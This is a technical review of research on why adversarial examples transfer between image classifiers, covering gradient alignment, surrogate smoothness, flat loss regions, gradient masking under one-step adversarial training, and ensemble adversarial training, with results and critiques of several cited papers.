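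### Alignment after one training step

BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the adversarial directions of two networks can align before the networks become accurate. He trained pairs of networks from different random weights, fed them different batches of images, and measured the angle between their adversarial directions after every step. The early alignment suggests that networks do not share these directions only because they have learned the same useful features.

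For two fully connected networks learning to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, the average angle over 100 test images started near 90°. After one training step on 128 images, it was below 40°. Both networks were still 50% accurate; one began to improve only at step 3 and the other at step 10. Convolutional networks showed a similar effect, as did a pair of VGG-11 networks learning to tell goldfish from white sharks in ImageNet.

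BenShmuel traced the effect to the first layer. Even when two networks were given different images, the first updates to their hidden units' weights were about 74° to 76° apart on average, compared with typically 89° for random vectors of the same dimension. This is probably because each update is a weighted sum of the images in the batch, and photographs have a lot in common, such as their overall brightness. If the updates are large enough to outweigh the random starting weights, each network's adversarial direction turns towards the updates.

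The size of the update depends on the optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent multiplies each gradient by the learning rate, so its updates are often very small because the gradients are. The optimizer Adam uses only the gradient's sign on its first step and changes nearly every weight by the full learning rate. The effect was therefore stronger with Adam, and plain gradient descent needed a higher learning rate to produce it.

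Some of this early alignment may last. BenShmuel trained pairs of convolutional networks on aeroplanes and cars at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001. The two rates gave about the same accuracy but very different angles between the paired networks' adversarial directions. He attributes the difference to stronger early alignment at the higher rate. The learning rate affects much else in training, so this evidence is only suggestive.

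The angles are also weaker evidence about transfer than they seem. BenShmuel replaced any angle a above 90° with 180° − a, so two networks with opposite adversarial directions count as perfectly aligned, even though a perturbation that fools one would make the other more confident in the right answer. He didn't report how many adversarial examples transferred, and a network with 50% accuracy on two classes has learned nothing for an attacker to exploit.

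### What the random starting weights change

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* tested the role of chance more directly, using 100 target networks that differed from the surrogate only in their random starting weights. On average, untargeted examples fooled 8% of the targets on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10. Targeted transfer, which here meant that the target gave the same wrong label as the surrogate, averaged 2% and 23%.

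Two surrogates with different starting weights agreed on about 80% of outcomes, but this overstates their similarity because many examples fooled no model. Agreement was far lower without those examples, though that figure is too low because the surrogates agreed on every example excluded.

The attack also makes chance look more important than it is, because its examples lie very close to the surrogate's decision boundary. Another network could share most of the surrogate's fragile directions and still classify many of these examples correctly.

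Still, some MNIST digits were easy to attack in many of the networks, whatever their starting weights. The share of target networks fooled had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all the examples but only 0.02 among different perturbations of the same digit. This pattern was weaker on CIFAR-10, where the two figures were 0.45 and 0.19, and different perturbations of one image often fooled different sets of networks.

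These results fit the two-layer proofs better than the infinite-width limit. The proofs allow training to end at many different networks and guarantee only that one particular perturbation fools them all. An attack on a single surrogate may never find that perturbation. In the infinite-width limit, networks that differ only in their starting weights learn the same function apart from their random starting outputs, so even examples just past the surrogate's boundary should transfer often. The average transfer rate of 8% on MNIST suggests that ordinary networks are far from that limit.

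## Does gradient alignment cause transfer?

Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transferred better when the two models' gradients aligned more closely. This is a correlation, and another property of the surrogate, such as its smoothness, could cause both the alignment and the transfer. Testing whether alignment causes transfer requires changing the alignment while keeping everything else the same. This is hard because most ways of changing a network's gradients also change how smooth they are.

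### What counts as a large cosine

The cosines between the gradients of networks trained on photographs are so small that the gradients can look unaligned. The baseline for comparison is the cosine expected by chance. If the target's gradient were a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions, its cosine with the surrogate's gradient would average zero and have a standard deviation of 1/√d. The cosine is the random vector's component along the surrogate's gradient, and the squares of the vector's d components add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d.

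| Images | d | Standard deviation of a chance cosine | Standard deviations in a cosine of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (28 × 28, grey) | 784 | 0.036 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32, colour) | 3,072 | 0.018 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet (224 × 224, colour) | 150,528 | 0.0026 | 19 |

For a large photograph, chance would almost never produce a cosine of 0.05, though it easily could for a single handwritten digit. This is true even though a cosine of 0.05 is an angle of 87°, which is close to perpendicular. Even the averages of 0.01 to 0.04 that Liu and colleagues measured are 4 to 16 standard deviations from zero for a single photograph, and averages over many photographs should vary less.

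Real gradients aren't random vectors, though. Both networks' gradients might be largest around the object in the picture and otherwise have nothing in common. If both were spread evenly over the same tenth of the pixel values, with unrelated signs, the standard deviation of their cosine would rise to 0.008, and a cosine of 0.05 would still be 6 standard deviations from zero.

But a perturbation's cosine with the target's gradient can be far above chance and still too small for the attack to fool the target. A perturbation of 16/255 in every pixel value has an ℓ2 length of about 24. If its cosine with the gradient is 0.05, only about 1.2 of that length points along the gradient. Random noise of the same size would typically contribute only 0.06. If a length of 1 along the gradient is just enough to fool the target, the attack succeeds at 16/255 but fails at 8/255, where that length is only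 0.6.

### Surrogates stopped early in training

A network's gradients change as it trains, so copies saved at different times are surrogates with different gradients but the same design and training data. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and saved a copy of each after every epoch (one pass through the training data). They used these copies to compute attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, then tested the attacks on separately trained networks.

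The usual surrogate is the copy with the lowest loss on held-out images, which here came between epochs 80 and 89. Earlier copies were far better surrogates. After an iterative attack computed on the usual copy of a ResNet-18, GoogLeNet classified 35.4% of the images correctly, and four other targets classified between 21.6% and 24.4% correctly. With the best earlier copy, these figures fell to 5.6% and to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Miller and Vosoughi picked the best copy after seeing the results, but under nearly every attack the same copy was best for all the targets, so luck in the selection can't explain much of the gain.

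If alignment caused the improvement, the copies whose attacks transferred best should also have had the gradients most like the targets'. Miller and Vosoughi averaged the cosine between the surrogate's and the target's gradients over clean test images. For every surrogate-target pair, the target did worse under attack when the cosine was higher (p < 0.001). That p-value probably overstates the evidence, because successive copies of a network are nearly identical. The cosine also jumped after epoch 30, when they cut the learning rate to a tenth, so that one change may account for much of the correlation. In many cases, the cosine stayed high after transfer peaked, even as the attacks got worse.

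The loss surface also changed. Miller and Vosoughi estimated its curvature, meaning how much the gradient changes over a short distance. Curvature was higher in the final copy than at the best epoch for all five architectures. It had a local minimum at the best epoch for all but MobileNetV2, which also gained least from early stopping. On ImageNet, ResNet-18's accuracy was about 21% whether the attack came from an early or a final copy of MobileNetV2. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, stopping early lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 17.1% to 5.3%.

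Results from attacks with momentum also support the idea that curvature traps attacks on small bumps in the surrogate's loss. Momentum adds a running total of past gradients to each step of an iterative attack, which helps the attack move past a bump. Momentum helped more when the surrogate's curvature was higher, with an average correlation of 0.86.

Finally, Miller and Vosoughi fitted a regression that predicted the targets' accuracy from the cosine, its square, the curvature and a constant for each surrogate architecture. The regression accounted for 68% of the variation in accuracy, and both the cosine and the curvature were significant. Alignment therefore still predicted transfer after they allowed for curvature, though the constants may account for much of the 68%.

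### Jagged loss surfaces

Because alignment is symmetric, it can't by itself explain why transfer is often stronger in one direction. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found a striking case on ImageNet. With a budget of 15 brightness levels out of 255, a five-step attack computed on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time. The same attack computed on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. (The paper's text gives 19.1%, which is the figure for FGSM.)

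The reason is that VGG-13 was a poor surrogate for ResNets and DenseNets. Images made for VGG-13 fooled those networks at most 26.8% of the time, but fooled another VGG network 90.7% of the time. A difference in how easily the targets are fooled doesn't explain the result, because DenseNet-121 and VGG-13 were about equally vulnerable to images made for ResNet-18, which fooled them 49.2% and 58.0% of the time, respectively.

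Wu and colleagues suggested that a surrogate's loss surface is jagged, so that its gradient contains local noise that other models don't share. To reduce the noise, they replaced the gradient g(x) with an average over m randomly perturbed copies of the image:

G(x) = (1/m) · Σᵢ g(x + ξᵢ)

Each ξᵢ is random noise with a standard deviation of 15 brightness levels per pixel value. The table compares this attack, using 20 copies per step, with plain iterative attacks at the same budget.

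| Surrogate | Target | Plain, 5 steps | Plain, 100 steps | Averaged, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | DenseNet-121 | 15.9% | 24.1% | 49.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-13 | 58.7% | 62.2% | 82.2% |

The last two attacks each compute 100 gradients, so extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. The smaller number of steps doesn't explain it either, because the plain attack did worse with five steps than with 100.

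Wu and colleagues also measured the cosine between the averaged gradient and the target's gradient, and it rose steadily with the number of copies. To see why, suppose that each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a model-specific part of length 5, and that the model-specific parts are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part. The cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's is then 1/26, or 0.04, about what Liu and colleagues measured between ResNets. If the surrogate's model-specific part varies independently from copy to copy, averaging 20 copies shrinks it to 5/√20, or 1.1, and the cosine rises to 0.13. In this model, smoothing helps because it improves alignment, so smoothness and alignment are not rival explanations of the gain.

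Wu and colleagues also split a ResNet-34's gradient at one photograph into a part along the averaged gradient and a part perpendicular to it. A small step in either direction fooled the ResNet-34. A small step along the averaged gradient also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large step in the perpendicular direction did not. For this one image, only the part along the averaged gradient transferred.

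The same idea may explain why deeper networks were often worse surrogates. In a test on MNIST, images made to fool a network with two hidden layers fooled other networks 48% to 53% of the time, compared with 29% to 31% for images made to fool a network with eight. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain this pattern and found exceptions to it on CIFAR-10.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Networks trained against very small adversarial perturbations make better surrogates than ordinary networks, but those trained against large perturbations make worse ones. Springer and colleagues attributed the improvement to robust features, which they think networks share more than they share fragile features. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, instead explain both effects by a trade-off between smoothness and gradient alignment.

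They measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue σ of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. This is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most, so a smoother model has a smaller σ. Adversarial training minimizes the loss at the worst perturbation δ within the budget, which they write as

J(x, y) + [max J(x + δ, y) − J(x, y)]

If the clean image is at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero and the bracketed term is about ½σε². Adversarial training therefore penalizes curvature, and doubling the training budget ε quadruples the penalty's weight.

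Zhang and colleagues found that curvature fell steeply as the training budget rose from zero, then levelled off. Gradient alignment with ordinary target networks, measured by cosine, fell gradually throughout. A small budget therefore makes the network much smoother with little loss of alignment, but raising the budget further keeps reducing alignment and adds little smoothness. They suggest that alignment falls because adversarial training trains the network on images unlike natural ones, so it learns from a different distribution than the target does.

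To test this suggestion, they trained surrogates on data altered in other ways. Label smoothing was the most informative case. It replaces the label "certainly a dog" with, for example, 90% dog and 10% shared among the other classes, and it made the surrogates smoother but less aligned with the targets. They also tried four kinds of regularization that leave the data unchanged. Three penalize large gradients, either of the loss with respect to the input, of the class scores with respect to the input, or of the loss with respect to the network's weights. The fourth, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), searches for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. SAM smoothed the surrogates less than the two input-gradient penalties did but aligned them better with other kinds of model.

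The table gives the success rates of untargeted attacks. For CIFAR-10, the surrogates were ResNet-18s and the attack budget was 4/255. For ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the surrogates were ResNet-50s and the budget was 8/255.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | ImageNette, VGG-16 | ImageNette, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.3% | 70.7% | 28.7% | 42.7% |
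| Label smoothing (10%) | 28.6% | 43.4% | 13.2% | 14.7% |
| Adversarial | 50.3% | 65.3% | 52.1% | 68.7% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 55.6% | 63.7% | 62.5% | 85.6% |
| Score-gradient penalty | 65.8% | 84.1% | 68.5% | 87.0% |
| Weight-gradient penalty | 52.5% | 62.8% | 33.3% | 51.1% |
| SAM | 64.3% | 88.5% | 58.7% | 72.8% |
| SAM and loss-gradient penalty | 58.2% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 92.6% |
| SAM and score-gradient penalty | 70.1% | 91.5% | 76.6% | 93.6% |

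Label smoothing is good evidence that a smooth surrogate isn't enough for good transfer, because it increased smoothness but reduced both alignment and transfer. On CIFAR-10, the loss-gradient penalty also made the surrogate much smoother, but its attacks transferred less well to DenseNet-121 than those from an ordinary network. These results conflict with a simple reading of Demontis and colleagues, who found that more strongly regularized models made better surrogates.

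The evidence for the trade-off itself is weaker. In targeted attacks, SAM beat the loss-gradient penalty in all 12 comparisons on CIFAR-10 but lost in 10 of 12 on ImageNette. The trade-off can explain either result, because a win for the smoother surrogate can be attributed to smoothness and a loss to alignment. Predicting the winner would require knowing how much each factor matters for a given dataset, and Zhang and colleagues accept that this may vary.

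The combined methods are a better test, because a surrogate that is both smoother and better aligned should do best in any case. SAM with the score-gradient penalty beat either method alone in all four columns. SAM with the loss-gradient penalty beat either method alone on ImageNette, but did worse than SAM alone on CIFAR-10. Combining two methods therefore doesn't guarantee that the surrogate keeps the strengths of each.

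### Flat regions under equal conditions

An attacker who can't retrain the surrogate can still look for an adversarial example in a flat part of its loss surface, where the loss stays high if the input changes slightly. The reasoning is that the target's loss surface is like a distorted version of the surrogate's, so a broad plateau on one probably appears on the other, while a narrow peak may not.

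In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two measures of flatness within a distance ξ of the adversarial example. Zeroth-order flatness is the largest drop in the classification loss within that distance. First-order flatness is ξ times the largest gradient norm within it. Lower values of either measure mean a flatter region. The researchers argue that an attack that uses only one measure can stop in a region that looks flat but has a sharp change nearby, and they propose combining the two.

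If both measures were computed exactly, the proposed combination of zeroth-order and first-order flatness would not detect any sharp change that first-order flatness misses. When an input moves a distance of at most ξ, its loss can't change by more than ξ times the largest gradient norm along the way, so first-order flatness is always at least as large as zeroth-order flatness at the same radius. The combination might still help in practice, because attacks only estimate these quantities from a few nearby points.

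Researchers often test a new attack against a weak selection of older ones, so results from separate papers can't show whether flatness helps. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, published in February 2026, tested every attack with the same ResNet-50 surrogate, the same 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The table gives the average success rate on the other 12 models, seven ordinary networks and five with defences.

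| Attack | Main change to the iterative attack | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | None | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 33.1% |
| GNP | Penalizes the gradient norm | 38.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | Momentum, corrected by nearby gradients | 48.8% |
| RAP | Seeks a high loss at the worst nearby point | 49.8% |
| GRA | Corrects the gradient with an average over nearby points | 65.4% |
| PGN | Penalizes the gradient norm | 68.2% |
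| MEF | Seeks a high loss at the worst nearby points, chosen by repeated sampling | 75.7% |

The two best attacks in this group, MEF and PGN, both search for flat regions, but doing so doesn't guarantee a high success rate. GNP and PGN both penalize the gradient norm, yet PGN's success rate is 29 percentage points higher. RAP and MEF both use the worst loss nearby, and their success rates differ by 26 points. The search method therefore matters at least as much as the kind of flatness.

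The comparison gives stronger support to the claim that using gradients from several nearby points helps. VMI-FGSM adds this to MI-FGSM and scores 16 points higher, consistent with what Wu and colleagues found by averaging. Several later attacks did no better than VMI-FGSM. The conditions were still not completely equal, because attacks that sample nearby points compute more gradients in each of the ten steps.

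The ranking also depends on the targets. RAP fooled VGG-16 87.8% of the time, while VMI-FGSM fooled it 70.8% of the time. Against a defence that removes noise from images before classifying them, RAP succeeded 26.5% of the time and VMI-FGSM 47.5%.

Attacks that transform the image before computing each gradient did even better. The best of them, OPS, averaged 90.4% on the same 12 models. OPS combines many transformations with random perturbations, so it also averages the gradient over different versions of an image. We can't tell from success rates whether these attacks work by finding flat regions or by removing the part of the gradient that other models don't share.

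### Training a surrogate to match another model

A more direct way to study alignment is to make two models more alike and see whether transfer improves. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned an ImageNet surrogate for one epoch so that its class probabilities matched those of a second network, called the witness. Neither network was the target. They used the original training images and minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

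At a budget of 4/255, attacks computed on the fine-tuned surrogate transferred better with a wide range of attack methods. The perturbations also changed mainly at low spatial frequencies, which carry broad shapes rather than fine detail. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack now exploits features that different models share.

However, fine-tuning also changed the size of the surrogate's gradients. The table gives the average ℓ2 norm of the input gradient over 1,000 ImageNet images.

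| Images | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | ViT-B/16, before | ViT-B/16, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.060 | 0.029 |
| With random noise | 0.057 | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.029 |
| Adversarial | 0.453 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.055 |

Ma and colleagues interpret the smaller gradients as a sign of a smoother loss surface and use this to explain the better transfer. A smaller gradient can't improve the attack by itself, because each step uses only the gradient's sign. But smaller gradients may also change more slowly, which could help. The loss surface does look flatter after fine-tuning in their pictures, but they chose an example for which the original attack had failed and the new one had succeeded, so it may not be typical.

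Training the surrogate on another model's probabilities made it more like that model and probably also smoothed its loss surface, since those probabilities act as softened labels. Label smoothing, which softens labels by a fixed rule, helps separate the two effects. In experiments by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, it made surrogates smoother but transfer worse. Transfer improved in the other study, where the softened labels came from a second network. This suggests that information about the second network contributed to the gain, although the two studies used different datasets and training schedules.

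### Training networks to have different gradients

If gradient alignment causes transfer, reducing it should protect a target model from transferred attacks. One could train several networks together, penalize similarity between their gradients, and combine their predictions, so that a perturbation that fools one network is less likely to fool the others. *TRS* proposes ensembles of this kind but also trains the networks to be smooth.

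The second requirement matters because two networks' gradients can be dissimilar and still share a direction. If the private parts in the earlier example grow from 5 to 10 while the shared part stays at 1, the cosine falls from 0.04 to 0.01. But an attacker who averages the surrogate's gradient over 100 perturbed copies of the image can shrink its private part from 10 to 1, which raises the cosine with the target's gradient to 0.07. Two models with low alignment at single points may therefore still share a weakness, which is why the upper bound in *TRS* guarantees low transfer only for smooth models.

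The lower bound, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues adapted, is no more useful for ordinary image networks. It has the form C − k√(1 − s), where s is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input in the data, and C and k are positive. Higher alignment raises the bound, as the gradient view predicts. But even if both models are perfectly accurate on clean inputs and the attack always fools the surrogate, the bound is at most about 1 − √(2 − 2s), which is above zero only if s is greater than 0.5. For gradients as close to perpendicular as those Liu and colleagues measured, the theorem does not guarantee any transfer.

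### Replacing parts of the surrogate's gradient

All the interventions so far retrain the surrogate or change the points at which the attacker computes its gradient. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues came closer to changing alignment alone. They studied ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, whose gradients become less aligned during an iterative attack, and asked which part of the gradient causes this.

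By the chain rule, a network's input gradient is a product of three factors:

(early layers) × (later layers) × (p − y)

The middle factor includes a mask that records which ReLUs are switched on. In the last factor, p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This factor sets how strongly the attack pushes each class score up or down.

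Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. After one step, the surrogate's probabilities might be (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the target's (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). For the surrogate, p − y is (−0.9, 0.8, 0.1), so the attack pushes the second class up eight times as hard as the third. For the target, p − y is (−0.4, 0.2, 0.2), so a white-box attack on it would push both equally. Each further step makes the surrogate more confident in the second class, which can move the two gradients further apart.

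Li and colleagues replaced two factors, p − y and the ReLU masks, one at a time with the target's own values. Both replacements clearly improved transfer. Replacing p − y helped more in the first steps, and replacing the masks helped slightly more by the end.

The surrogate's weights stayed the same in this experiment, so a smoother surrogate can't explain the gain. That makes the experiment the best evidence that misaligned gradients limit transfer. But the replacement also gives the attacker information about the target at every step, and replacing all three factors would produce an ordinary white-box attack. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference between surrogates is due to alignment. It also covers only pairs of networks with the same design.

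Li and colleagues then designed an attack that doesn't need the target. It splits the surrogate into early layers h and later layers, and passes the later layers

h(x) + [h(x′) − h(x)]/γ

where x is the clean image, x′ is the altered one and γ is greater than 1. This shrinks the change in the features, so the surrogate's predictions become less wrong and probably closer to the target's. The gradients stayed better aligned than in the ordinary attack, especially after the first 20 steps, and after 100 steps the success rate was 4 percentage points higher. Some of that gain may have another cause, because the attack now has to produce a larger change in the features to fool the surrogate.

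## Does adversarial training remove the shared weakness or hide it?

Adversarial training makes a network resist the attack used in training, but this doesn't show whether the adversarial examples near the network's inputs have disappeared. They may still be there, with the network's gradients no longer leading an attacker to them, which researchers call gradient masking. An attack computed on another model helps to tell these cases apart, because it doesn't use the gradients of the adversarially trained network.

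### Training on one-step attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST to minimize the average of its loss on each clean digit and its loss on the same digit altered by FGSM:

½·J(x, y) + ½·J(x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y)

They recomputed the perturbations throughout training, so the attack always suited the network's current weights. The table gives error rates on altered digits.

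| Digits altered to fool | Ordinary network's error | Adversarially trained network's error |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| The adversarially trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

Training on random noise did not work as well as adversarial training. A network trained on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM digits. Random noise is usually almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it rarely makes a digit harder to classify, and the network learns little from it.

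The 19.6% is slightly odd because a white-box attacker knows more than one who has only a surrogate, yet the transferred digits caused slightly more errors than the white-box ones. The gap is only 1.7 points, but Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues later cited it in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) as an early hint of a problem.

A linear classifier couldn't have this problem. FGSM finds the worst perturbation of a linear classifier exactly, so with y as 1 or −1, the loss on the altered input is

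log(1 + e^−(y·score − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)))

The four-pixel classifier's absolute weights add up to 10, so a perturbation budget of 0.1 can lower its score from 0.9 to −0.1. Training can make the perturbed score positive only by finding weights that actually withstand the perturbation. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the input, which gives training another way to lower the loss.

### An inference about black-box attacks

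Kurakin and colleagues scaled the method to ImageNet with Inception v3. In every batch of 32 images, they altered half with a single step towards the class that the network rated least likely. They chose the perturbation size at random, up to 16/255, because networks trained with one fixed size resisted only perturbations of that size. The table gives accuracy at 16/255.

| Images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
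|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative attack towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Iterative attack away from the correct class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training almost eliminated the damage from the one-step attack but made practically no difference to the damage from iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, but this took a lot of computation and didn't help.

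"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" avoids FGSM as the training attack because of an effect it calls label leaking. A network trained with FGSM correctly classified 87.0% of FGSM images with a perturbation size of 16/255, but only 76.6% of clean images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, which is so predictable that the network can apparently learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared with an attack that steps towards the least likely class, which doesn't use the correct label.

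Kurakin and colleagues concluded that their network also had some "indirect robustness" to black-box attacks. It resisted one-step attacks, which transferred well between ordinary networks, and the iterative attacks that fooled it had transferred less often. An attacker without the network's parameters therefore seemed to have no good option. This conclusion depended on the assumption that a network which resists one-step attacks computed on itself will also resist those computed on other networks.

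### How training can corrupt the gradient

As an invented example of how the assumption can fail, suppose an attacker can move a training image along a single line, by up to 1 in either direction. The network's loss is 0.1 at the image, 0.1 at the left end and 3 at the right end. The loss rises to the right, so FGSM moves the image to the right end, and training records a loss of 3.

Training can lower this number by flattening the whole slope, which removes the adversarial example. It can also put a small dip in the loss surface just to the right of the image, so that the loss falls slightly before it climbs. The gradient at the image then points left, and FGSM moves the image to the left end, where the training loss is 0.1, even though the loss at the right end is still 3.

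Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum. The loss on the FGSM image is low, but the largest loss within the budget is not:

J(x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y) ≪ max J(x + δ, y)

An attacker whose surrogate has no such dip will still move the image to the right-hand end. An attacker who takes a random step to the right, past the dip, before computing the gradient will also move it there.

They found this pattern in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The network misclassified 22.0% of clean images and 26.6% of images altered by a one-step white-box attack, which is computed on the network itself. The same attack computed on four other networks raised the error rate to between 35.2% and 36.3%. The worst of 20 transferred attacks raised it to 40.8%, adding about four times as many errors as the white-box attack.

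Other measurements suggested that the gradient was distorted. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The average cosine between the one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss surface was not simply flat around the images. One-step images made on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks. They fooled Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for images made on an ordinary Inception v3. The network had learned to classify the perturbations correctly, and it had also made the attack produce worse ones.

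In the most direct test, Tramèr and colleagues moved every pixel up or down at random by half the budget, then used the other half for a single gradient step. Adding the random step raised the adversarially trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Replacing the random step with a gradient step of the same size gave only 58.3%, so at the clean image, moving along this network's gradient was less effective than moving in a random direction. The random step raised the ordinary network's error much less, from 69.6% to 80.0%.

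Training on the randomized attack doesn't solve the problem either. On MNIST, a network trained this way classified more than 90% of digits correctly under that attack, but only 18.0% under a 20-step PGD attack.

Gradient alignment at the clean image can't predict transfer to a masked network. The formula of Demontis and colleagues treats the target's loss as roughly linear over the step. Under that assumption, no transferred step can outperform a white-box step of the same size, because no cosine exceeds 1. Masking breaks the assumption, and several transferred steps did outperform white-box steps on the masked network.

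The result also fits poorly with the idea that networks are fragile because they are too linear. Goodfellow and colleagues expected less linear models to resist attack better. One-step training did make the loss surface less linear near the images, but most of the apparent protection was illusory. Some of it was real, since the worst transferred attack on an ordinary Inception v3 gave 51.2% error.

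### How far the decision boundary moves

On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarially training the target increased the average distance between its decision boundary and the surrogate's from 0.32 to 0.63. Their attack, with a perturbation budget of 5, still moved digits well past both boundaries. They concluded that adversarial training had left the boundary roughly where it was and had mainly made the gradient less informative.

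That conclusion depends on the large budget. Going by the averages, a perturbation of length 2 is enough to cross an ordinary target's boundary, but an adversarially trained target's boundary could be as far away as 2.27. That is an improvement against small perturbations. The view that different models' boundaries lie close together explains the failure against large ones well. A transferred attack only has to move the input across the target's boundary, so corrupting the target's gradient does not stop it.

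The ImageNet networks offer more evidence that adversarial examples remained after one-step training. Tramèr and colleagues took 500 images and searched around each for up to 100 perpendicular directions that followed the gradient and fooled the network. For an ordinary Inception v3, 30% of images had more than 50 such directions. For the adversarially trained one, at budgets of 10 brightness levels or more, about 80% of images had none, while most of the others had at least 90. The images with none can't all have been safe, because the randomized attack fooled the same network on 64.8% of images. The search missed adversarial examples because it relied on a misleading gradient.

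### Borrowing perturbations from other networks

One-step training fails because the network being trained also determines the perturbations it trains on. As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the perturbations from other networks.

1. Train one or more ordinary networks and fix their weights.
2. For each batch of training images, choose at random either one of the fixed networks or the network in training.
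3. Compute one-step perturbations on the chosen network for half of the images in the batch.
4. Update the network in training on the whole batch, using the correct labels.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the next batch.

The network being trained can't weaken a fixed network's perturbations by changing its own gradient, so it has to learn to classify them correctly. The table gives ImageNet error rates at a budget of 16/256. For the last column, Tramèr and colleagues computed several kinds of attack on networks not used in training and took the worst result.

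| Network and training | Clean images | White-box one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
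| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The worst transferred attack raised the ordinary Inception v3's error by 29 percentage points over its error on clean images. The increase was 19 points after one-step training and 10 after ensemble training with two fixed networks. Adding a third fixed network made little further difference, which suggests that using perturbations from a network other than the one being trained matters more than using varied perturbations. Ensemble training also reduced the masking, as the one-step attack reached 13% or 18% of the iterative attack's loss, up from 7%.

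But strong white-box attacks, both iterative and randomized, fooled the ensemble-trained networks about as often as they had fooled the network trained by Kurakin and colleagues. The adversarial examples still existed, and ensemble training had only made them harder to find using another network.

The results on MNIST were mixed. Training with three fixed networks lowered the worst transferred error of one convolutional network from 29.3% to 14.5%, but training with one fixed network raised that of a fully connected network from 32.5% to 38.6%.

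### Stronger transferred attacks

Tramèr and colleagues hoped that a network which resists attacks from a few fixed networks would resist attacks from others. They supported this with a theorem adapted from research on learning from several sources of data. With probability at least 1 − p, a network trained on N perturbed images satisfies

error on a new attack − error on the training attacks ≤ D + 2R + O(√(ln(1/p)/N))

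Here R measures how flexible the class of networks is, and it shrinks as N grows. D measures how different the new attack is from the training attacks. For each training attack, some pair of networks in the class has the largest change in rate of agreement between that attack and the new one, and D is the average of these largest changes. Deep networks are flexible enough that two of them could agree on nearly all of the training perturbations and disagree on nearly all of the new ones. D could then be close to 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

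A public competition held with the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference tested the method against other people's attacks. Attackers submitted altered images without feedback from the defences, and the organizers scored each defence by its average accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues report that their ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 defences in the first round. It scored 95.3%, close to its 97.9% accuracy on the clean images, which the organizers had chosen to be easy.

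After the first round they published the network, so other entrants could attack it with white-box methods, and most of the final defences built on it. The final winner, which used a new denoising method, also averaged 95.3% accuracy, but some attacks cut that to as little as 11.8%. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the published network, and its accuracy never fell below 53.6%.

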